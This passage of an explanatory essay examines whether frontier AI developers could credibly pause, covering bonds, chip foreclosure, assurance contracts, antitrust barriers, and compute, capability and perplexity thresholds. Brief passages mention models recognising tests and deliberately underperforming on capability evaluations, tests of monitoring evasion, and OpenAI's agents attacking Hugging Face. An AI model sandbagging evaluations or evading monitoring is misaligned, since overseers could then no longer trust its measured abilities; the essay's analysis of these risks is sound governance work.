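In Gan's scenario, the final model without any protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Reducing the danger to the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months with all the laboratory's compute on safety research, and the deadline allows only 30 months for all development. The laboratory therefore cannot meet both guarantees if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes. The best method he constructs, in which the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research, needs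 at least 69% of the assumed productivity, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

A company that promises the public a level of safety and its investors a release date could break one of those promises without intending to. It would be safer to stake a bond on a promise such as not to train on a particular cluster. The company can always keep that promise, although keeping it doesn't guarantee any level of safety.

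### Giving up the chips

A developer can most convincingly promise not to train a model by giving up the ability to train it. It could stop buying compute, sell the chips it has, or give someone else control of them. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that removes an option instead of penalizing the developer for taking it.

A developer could make its promise to stop more believable just by no longer buying chips. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. A developer that stopped training for a year but kept buying chips could therefore restart at twice its old speed. The longer it kept its promise, the more it would gain by breaking it, so a bond large enough to deter it at the start could become too small.

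A developer could sell its chips, which would be quick and easy to see, but the most likely buyer is another developer, so a rival would gain compute and the world's total would stay the same. The seller could also rent computing power from a cloud company the next day, so its promise would have to cover rented chips. Destroying the chips would keep them from a rival, but a board is unlikely to approve that.

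A less wasteful option is to give outsiders control over which large computing jobs the developer can run. If every large job on a cluster needed digital approval from at least four of five outside keyholders, any two of them could block a training run, but the developer could keep serving customers. The keyholders would need a way to tell training from serving customers, such as monitoring built into the chips. The developer also shouldn't control the building, since its engineers could probably bypass the approval system with enough time and physical access.

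Patell and Guest suggest a version of this in which the United States would keep many of its chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host might seize or destroy the chips. They could stay there indefinitely, so there would be no repayment date to wait for. A company could do the same, but it would have to trust the host not to take the chips for some other reason.

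Giving up the chips does well on all four tests. Inspectors can count chips, a developer would struggle to replace a large cluster unnoticed, and replacing it would be slow and expensive. The board can't get the chips back by amending a policy.

The same permanence makes a company unlikely to choose it. If the limit were set wrongly, the developer could not correct it quickly. The developer would also lose compute it needs to serve customers and do safety research, and in Gan's models that research is what makes a pause worthwhile.

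Anthropic has instead signed contracts that commit it to growth. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, while Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. These contracts bind the company to growth because it will need enough revenue to pay for the compute whether or not it trains another model.

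Even if a developer gave up all its chips and deleted its model weights, its researchers would remember how they made the models. A company in California can't promise that its researchers will stop when it does, because state law generally voids agreements not to work for a competitor. In 2021, a group of OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic. Investors can fund a new company quickly. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who removed Altman, left OpenAI in May 2024, and by September his new company had raised $1 billion with about ten employees.

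## Could rival companies agree to stop together?

A developer that is afraid to stop alone may still be willing to promise to stop if its rivals do. But it is difficult to get everyone to make that promise at once. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no company could be confident the others would follow.

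An assurance contract is meant to solve this problem. Each party signs a promise that takes effect only when enough others have signed it. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

### What an assurance contract can and can't do

In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, two companies get 3 each if both stop and 2.1 each if both build. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.8. Now let them sign a contract to stop that takes effect only if both sign. If both keep their word, the payoffs are:

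| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3, 3 | 2.1, 2.1 |
| **A refuses** | 2.1, 2.1 | 2.1, 2.1 |

If B refuses to sign, A loses nothing by signing, because the contract never takes effect and both companies build as they would have anyway. If B signs, A gains 0.9 by signing too. Neither company risks ending up with 0.8 by stopping while the other builds.

But once the contract is in force, the companies are back in the original game. If A secretly builds while B keeps its word, A gets 4 instead of 3. The contract needs something else to hold it together, such as a fine or an inspector. Suppose an inspector catches A with probability $p$, early enough for B to restart on equal terms. A then gets 2.1 if caught and 4 if not, so it does better to keep its word when

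$$2.1p + 4(1-p) < 3,$$

which is true when $p$ is above about 53%. No fine is necessary, because a cheat who gets caught loses the benefits of the agreement. If B would restart from behind, the inspector has to be more reliable than this.

In the stag hunt, the more dangerous version of the game, building alone is worth only 2.5, while keeping the contract is worth 3. Neither company would want to cheat, so signing the contract would be enough.

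A contract among more companies has to set how many must sign before it takes effect. Suppose there are five companies and each is 80% likely to sign, independently of the others. A contract that needs all five has a 33% chance of taking effect, and one that needs four has a 74% chance. But if four are enough, a company does best by being the one that doesn't sign, since it can build while the others stop, and companies that see this will be less likely to sign. Requiring all five removes that temptation because any refusal cancels the deal, but it also lets the most reckless company block it.

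### Pausing when any company finds a danger

Companies also have to agree on what would make them pause and when they could start again. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in 2023 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in which one company's discovery of a dangerous ability would stop work at the others too. It has five steps:

1. Evaluate: developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
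2. Pause: if a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and stops publishing related research.
3. Notify: the developer tells its rivals, either directly, through a public announcement or through a third party. The rivals then pause work on similar models of their own.
4. Analyse: the developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
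5. Resume: work starts again once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

This scheme requires much less of companies than a general moratorium, because nobody pauses until a model fails a safety test. It also makes it easier for a company to admit to a dangerous result, because its closest rivals have to stop too, whereas under Anthropic's old pledge they could have carried on.

The developer would still lose sales, so it would have a reason not to test very hard. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers or giving an outside body the right to see documents and interview staff. They also repeat advice that developers should plan in advance how to use idle computing power during a pause and avoid promising release dates.

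They don't specify how dangerous a model must be to fail or how closely another model must resemble it to count as similar. A rival that doesn't want to pause will say its model is different. If several developers used the same auditor, the auditor could examine all their models and settle the question. But a company far enough behind might have no similar models, and it could use the pause to catch up.

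The industry had a chance to try something like this in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, which is close to the third step. But no rule linked one company's response to another's, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to restart.

### Pledges by researchers

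Researchers could also make an assurance contract with one another, without waiting for their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes a pledge to stop advancing AI for at least $K$ months if at least $N$ employees of each frontier laboratory sign. A signatory could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but do only safety research.

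The first step would be to survey researchers on what values of $N$ and $K$ they would accept and what would put them off. If enough were willing, the organisers would build a secure website, check that each signatory worked at one of the laboratories and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. Until then, the website would show how many people had signed at each laboratory, without naming the laboratories. Signatories could see how close the pledge was to taking effect and make plans, and they could withdraw if their circumstances changed.

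Secrecy protects people from being the only ones at their company to object, but not from what happens once the walkout starts. They could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers could face consequences beyond job loss. According to the proposal, there is also probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address, and one leak could expose everyone who had signed.

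*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition signed by employees of AI companies, suggests that the trigger would be hard to meet. It acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Fortune (2026) quotes its statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

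By 28 July, the petition had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. Signing it did not require anyone to give up a day's work. The walkout proposal would require signatures from all four of these companies and from xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If $N$ were 100, the pledge would fail at Meta even if every Meta employee who signed the petition also signed the pledge.

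Some signatories had more power than the petition suggests. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, both signed, though either could have argued inside his own company for slowing down. The walkout would work only while laboratories need ordinary researchers, and their influence may be shrinking. Quartz reported in June that Claude was already contributing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase.

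### What the companies said and signed in 2026

The month before the petition, the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, published an essay calling for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote it, told CNN that the AI industry was like a car with a gas pedal and no brake. For a pause to work, the essay said, several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. It warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever secretly continued could gain the lead.

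The essay also included a conditional promise. Anthropic wrote that if other developers near the frontier verifiably slowed down or paused, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" too. This is weaker than signing an assurance contract, because an expectation can change and the promise had no set terms for a rival to accept. Felstead reports that Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to adjudicate, and that no institution yet has the authority and technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous.

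Rivals began to agree in public on 12 September. According to Berkowitz, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

They endorsed a three-step plan. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators to check whether they kept their safety commitments. Developers in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. This was a real change, and embedded evaluators could make a later agreement easier to check. But the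 four men didn't say how much their companies would slow down, or what would happen if one didn't.

On 29 September, the companies signed a White House document called the Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as Trump, the leaders of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Each company also promised to have an internal team make sure that these controls worked.

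Under the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe the commitments as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the plan also included independent audits, and Amodei later said the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Audits would be useful for checking a joint slowdown, but the accord didn't commit the companies to slow down together.

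The companies were still signing joint principles in December. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles. The principles call for a "human-centred approach" to AI. Rivals can agree to that more easily than to a limit on training, because it doesn't require any of them to stop doing anything.

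### Why a joint halt could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal "per se", which means they don't consider the competitors' reasons. Limiting output can raise prices just as price-fixing does. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake half as much bread, they can charge more for each loaf, even if they never discuss prices.

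A joint halt is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead thinks a court could therefore condemn it without considering whether it made anyone safer. The companies might lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

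Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company still risks years in court, with damages tripled if it loses. Felstead argues that this risk may deter companies even from testing models together or sharing safety information.

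For a promise to stop, the awkward part is that the same features make it credible and make it legally dangerous. Written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating give each company a reason to trust the others. They also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead's assessment of them shows the problem:

| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk |
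|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public puts pressure on them | Low, because each decides for itself |
| Joint agreement | They have promised one another | High, because a court could treat it as a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| Legal duty | The law requires it | Mostly disappears |

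### The lawsuit over the September statements

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a complaint in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the statements of 12 September, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July petition as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

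The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The case still seems to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling by early December 2026.

The hard part for the plaintiffs is showing that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint needs facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Here, one chief executive made a public proposal and leaders of three rivals endorsed it within nine hours, which is more than similar behaviour. But they agreed on a direction without naming any limit. That is probably the companies' best defence, and it also gives anyone worried about AI a good reason not to rely on those statements.

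### What would make it lawful

A law that required every frontier developer to stop at a certain point would provide the best protection, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It would also bind companies that had refused to sign an agreement. Amodei's November outline for legislation would move partway toward such a law by setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

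Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the government wouldn't have to join. That would let companies talk but not agree to stop selling better models, so a joint halt would need a broader exemption. Even the narrow waiver has powerful opponents. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

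Federal agencies could help without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead would like new guidance to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. Such guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

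The remaining option is for each company to decide independently. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work on safety, which is true of steps a company would take whatever its rivals did. Several companies could publish their own limits, let outside evaluators report whether they had kept to them, and respond to what they saw their rivals do. If they gave one another no assurances, they would face much less legal risk, but they would also be free to change their minds, which is the problem an assurance contract is supposed to solve.

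### Who gains from a joint slowdown?

Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition more than they want safety. David Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of generic drugs can't enter the market. It objects especially to restrictions on open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's products.

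A rule can benefit a company and still be justified. Alaga and Schuett also say participants shouldn't open-source frontier models, because a developer can't restrict access to a model that anyone can download. But this doesn't show that every restriction Anthropic wants is necessary, and Anthropic shouldn't be the one to decide which ones are.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. An exemption could be abused, since executives who meet to discuss whether a model is safe to release could easily end up discussing which release dates would suit them all. Felstead, who wants legal protection for safety agreements, also opposes a general exemption and asks for conditions that would prevent ordinary collusion. Requiring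 an official to attend the meetings and the minutes to be published would be a reasonable start.

The companies reply that they have acted without waiting for special treatment. Amodei writes that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture, and it brought in embedded evaluators before any law required them. Its delay to pretraining in November partly meets Sacks's challenge to slow down voluntarily. These steps are evidence of sincerity, but they don't settle who should write the rules for everyone else. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

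How much a leader can gain from an agreement depends on its design. If every company stops on the same day for a year, the leader keeps the best model on the market for the whole year, even if its closest rival was only two months behind. If they agree on a maximum level of capability instead, the leader has to stop first and the others can catch up. A leader that accepts this second kind of agreement gives up its advantage, so it is harder to accuse it of using safety to protect its position.

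## Where would the line be drawn, and could anyone measure it?

Developers need to know what an agreement forbids, and "advanced AI" is too vague a term for that. Two honest engineers could disagree about whether the same model is advanced, and a company under pressure would pick the reading that let it carry on. A usable line specifies what to measure, the limit, and how and when to measure it. If a company promised not to use more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model, outsiders could catch it breaking that promise, whereas they could argue for years over whether it had built something "too powerful".

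Most proposals rely on one of three quantities.

| Line | What it measures | How outsiders could check it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used to train a model | Estimate them from chips, electricity and time | Better algorithms get more from the same operations |
| Capability test | What the finished model can do | Test the model | Models outgrow the tests or recognise them |
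| Perplexity limit | How well the pretrained model predicts text | Run the pretrained model on text it hasn't seen | Later training adds abilities that the figure misses |

### Counting operations

An operation here means one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter, meaning each of the model's weights that takes part in processing that token. Two of the six go into predicting the token and four into working out how to adjust the weight. With $N$ active parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is about

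$$C \approx 6ND.$$

In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's Opus 4 models has 450 billion active parameters and was trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. Training would then have taken $6 \times 4.5\times10^{11} \times 2.7\times10^{13}$, or about $7.3 \times 10^{25}$, operations.

An inspector who knows nothing about the model could calculate the same figure from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 of these chips do $10^{19}$ operations a second and finish the training run in about 84 days. The developer also knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, so a compute threshold can block a model before training begins.

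Outsiders often lack even the hardware figures. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models. The highest estimate is about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outsiders had assumed far more. Anthropic had encouraged them to expect growth. In a note posted by Willison (2025) in March 2025, the company said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a $10^{26}$ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

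California's SB 53 also sets its threshold for frontier models at $10^{26}$ training operations, so most of the 2026 models from Anthropic, a leading developer, fell below it. The law may still cover Anthropic because of its largest models, which Nesov thinks could have exceeded the threshold.

### Why a fixed threshold loosens

If algorithms become $r$ times as efficient each year, then after $t$ years a threshold of $C$ operations allows a model that would have taken $C r^t$ operations to train at the start. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. At that rate, a threshold of $10^{26}$ set today would in two years allow a model that now takes $9 \times 10^{26}$, which is close to the estimate for Astra. To keep capability where it was, regulators would have to lower the threshold to $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ after one year and $1.1 \times 10^{25}$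 after two. Each cut would extend the limit to smaller clusters, which are far more numerous and so harder to inspect.

backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models take less compute than the planners thought, some unwatched clusters may already be large enough. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, since the strongest models still take more than the rest. Even if he is right, the threshold would need frequent cuts.

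Developers can also add capability after pretraining. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how they shifted from ever larger pretraining runs to heavy reinforcement learning on pretrained models, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that regulation becomes more complex beyond the "pretraining frontier", the capability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. A threshold that counts only pretraining would miss the capability added afterward.

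Counting all training would help, but it would still leave out the operations a model uses once it is running. A model can solve problems in an hour that it couldn't solve in a minute, and a company can run thousands of copies at once.

The counting rules are open to dispute too. A company can train a small model on the output of a large one, so the rules have to specify whether the large model's operations count. They also have to specify how precise the numbers in each operation must be. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Two companies could run identical chips for the same number of days and report totals that differ by that factor.

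### What a capability test can settle

A capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of how the developer made it. That is much closer to what people are afraid of, which is why Anthropic's original RSP and similar policies used such tests as triggers. But a developer can run the test only after at least some of the training, when there is already a model to steal.

A test can also be inconclusive. Anthropic's models pass most of its quick biology tests, but that doesn't settle how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

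Some invented numbers show why a pass means so little. Suppose the testers think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Every dangerous model would pass a quick biology quiz, but so would 80% of the harmless ones. A fail would bring the 20% down to zero. A pass raises it only to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\times 0.8} \approx 24\%.$$

The quiz was useful while models were failing it, and it stopped being useful at about the time the answer began to matter.

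Better evidence takes longer to collect. Anthropic supported a large trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, but the results were still ambiguous.

The effect of a commitment therefore depends heavily on what it requires when the evidence is unclear. If the developer must stop only when tests show that a model is dangerous, it can continue while the results are ambiguous. If it must stop until tests show that the model is safe, it would have to stop now. Anthropic took a middle course when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution but kept building.

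Tests also become too easy as models improve. An Anthropic article republished by 53AI describes a benchmark in which AI systems had to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can handle, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of 16 hours or more and said this was near the limit of what its tasks could measure. If an agreement had drawn its line at 24 hours, METR could not have told whether the model had crossed it.

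Models also sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. In a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspects a test.

A model might deliberately do badly on a capability test, and its score would then look just like a weaker model's. A model whose output includes a suspicion that it is being tested may still be performing at its full ability. Testers can try to bring out hidden abilities with extra training, but they need deep access to the model.

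### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Let $p_i$ be the probability that it gave to the $i$-th token before seeing it. Its average loss over $n$ tokens, and its perplexity, are

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

If the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the perplexity is 2. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A model that gives half the correct tokens a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of one quarter also scores 2, so perplexity doesn't show what a model is good at predicting.

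Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models this way and base shared safety standards on the results. He thinks most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous amount of text. Perplexity has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. When better algorithms produce a better pretrained model from the same number of operations, its perplexity falls, so the improvement counts against the limit.

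Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although they help its competitors see where it stands. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The sample is small, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

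### OpenAI's evolving limits

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman made a broader proposal based on this measure. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) quotes them as saying that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

One proposal is that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and should pass each limit only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal describes perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

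The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Stephen Downes, commenting on OpenAI's post, says it amounts to having no limits. This is a bit harsh, since OpenAI presents the proposal as a starting point, but a developer couldn't break this commitment yet because there is no number to exceed. Measuring AI "relative to people" could also weaken the limit later. If human ability includes what people can do with AI tools, every better tool a company sells becomes a reason to raise the limit on its next model.

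### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's own curve and offering to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but doesn't think it can serve as the limit. His best evidence is a comparison of the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

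| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. The difference is mostly reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the scores come from different evaluation set-ups, though that is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap.

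The longer record also suggests that a perplexity limit could have gone unreached for years while models became far more capable. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The loss then started falling quickly in 2026, but Radar Digital reports that capability measures did not speed up to match.

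Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that changes in training could raise a model's loss at almost no cost and without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero.

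A developer could also hide progress less obviously, by training a model to give the correct token a probability of one in a million in 1% of cases. Each of those tokens would add 13.8 to the total loss instead of about 0.9, raising the average by about 0.13. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, this increase would hide ten months of progress at its 2026 pace, or about six years at the earlier pace.

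A limit would give companies a reason to make their models look worse on tests than they are. Companies normally want the opposite, which is much harder to arrange. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch crude attempts by reading the training code and data, and by retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. But some cases would be unclear even to a good auditor. For example, a company may have a sound technical reason to switch to predicting several tokens at once, or to divide text into tokens differently, and its old and new figures may then no longer be comparable.

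Finally, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't behave as intended. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The objection is serious because a rule meant to reduce danger could move work into the stage of training that developers control least well.

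Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't provide for one. They worry more about what happens when the limit ends, because researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody was allowed to use at full scale. If algorithms improve threefold in a year and training runs would otherwise have grown 4.3-fold (their average annual growth since 2010), the first run after a one-year limit could have about 13 times the effective compute of the last one before it. A company that broke its promise could make the same jump, so the temptation to break it grows the longer the limit lasts. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict work on pretraining algorithms.

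### Easy to check or close to the danger

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants more focus on how much of the development work AI does and on whether people are getting better at monitoring it. These measures relate much more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but they are harder to check. Estimating the speed-up requires judging how fast the research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

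An inspector can estimate compute from outside the building, but needs the pretrained model and probably the training code to check perplexity. A capability test requires the finished model and some confidence that the results show its full ability. To measure how much AI speeds up research, the inspector has to understand the work of the whole company. The limits that are easiest to check therefore track the danger least well, so a developer that wants to show it has stopped has to choose between a limit outsiders can verify and one that better reflects the danger they are worried about.

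Regulators could make up for a poor measure by setting the limit low, but this has drawbacks. If a model that takes $9 \times 10^{26}$ operations today would be dangerous, a fixed threshold would have to be set at $10^{26}$ to last two years. By the estimates above, that threshold would already forbid Astra but allow most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier.

A low compute threshold would work better as a trigger for closer inspection than as the limit itself. A developer planning a training run above it would have to let outsiders test the model during training. The threshold could fall by a factor of three each year unless an outside body voted to keep it where it was. A delay in updating the rule would then make it stricter. If the threshold was falling too fast, the developer, which knows the most about its own algorithms, would have a reason to share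 what it knows.

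## How could outsiders check that no large model is being trained?

No single document can prove that a developer hasn't trained a model, though one training log can be enough to prove that it has. Suppose a company promises never to use more than $10^{26}$ operations on a training run. An inspector who finds a larger run has proved a breach. But visiting a data centre and finding it serving customers doesn't prove compliance, because the forbidden run could happen elsewhere or at another time. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof.

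To rule out a training run, outsiders need a complete count of the chips that could do it and evidence of how those chips have been used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), separates declared from undeclared compute. For declared compute, inspectors check that it produced the models and outputs the developer reports, and that these follow the rules. For undeclared compute, they check that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A promise not to train is hard to check mostly because of undeclared compute.

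### What share of the world's chips a run would need

The number of chips needed for a run of $C$ operations is

$$\text{chips} = \frac{C}{r\,t},$$

where $r$ is the number of operations each chip does per second and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. At 40% of its top speed, as in the earlier estimate, an H100 does about $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, and 100 days is $8.64\times10^{6}$ seconds. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would therefore keep about 29,000 H100s busy for 100 days.

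Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The training limits they collect from published proposals for international agreements range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. The table counts each chip as one H100 and uses their figure of about one kilowatt per chip.

| Limit on operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Share of world stock | Power |
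|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 290 | 0.0014% | 0.3 MW |
| $10^{25}$ | 2,900 | 0.014% | 3 MW |
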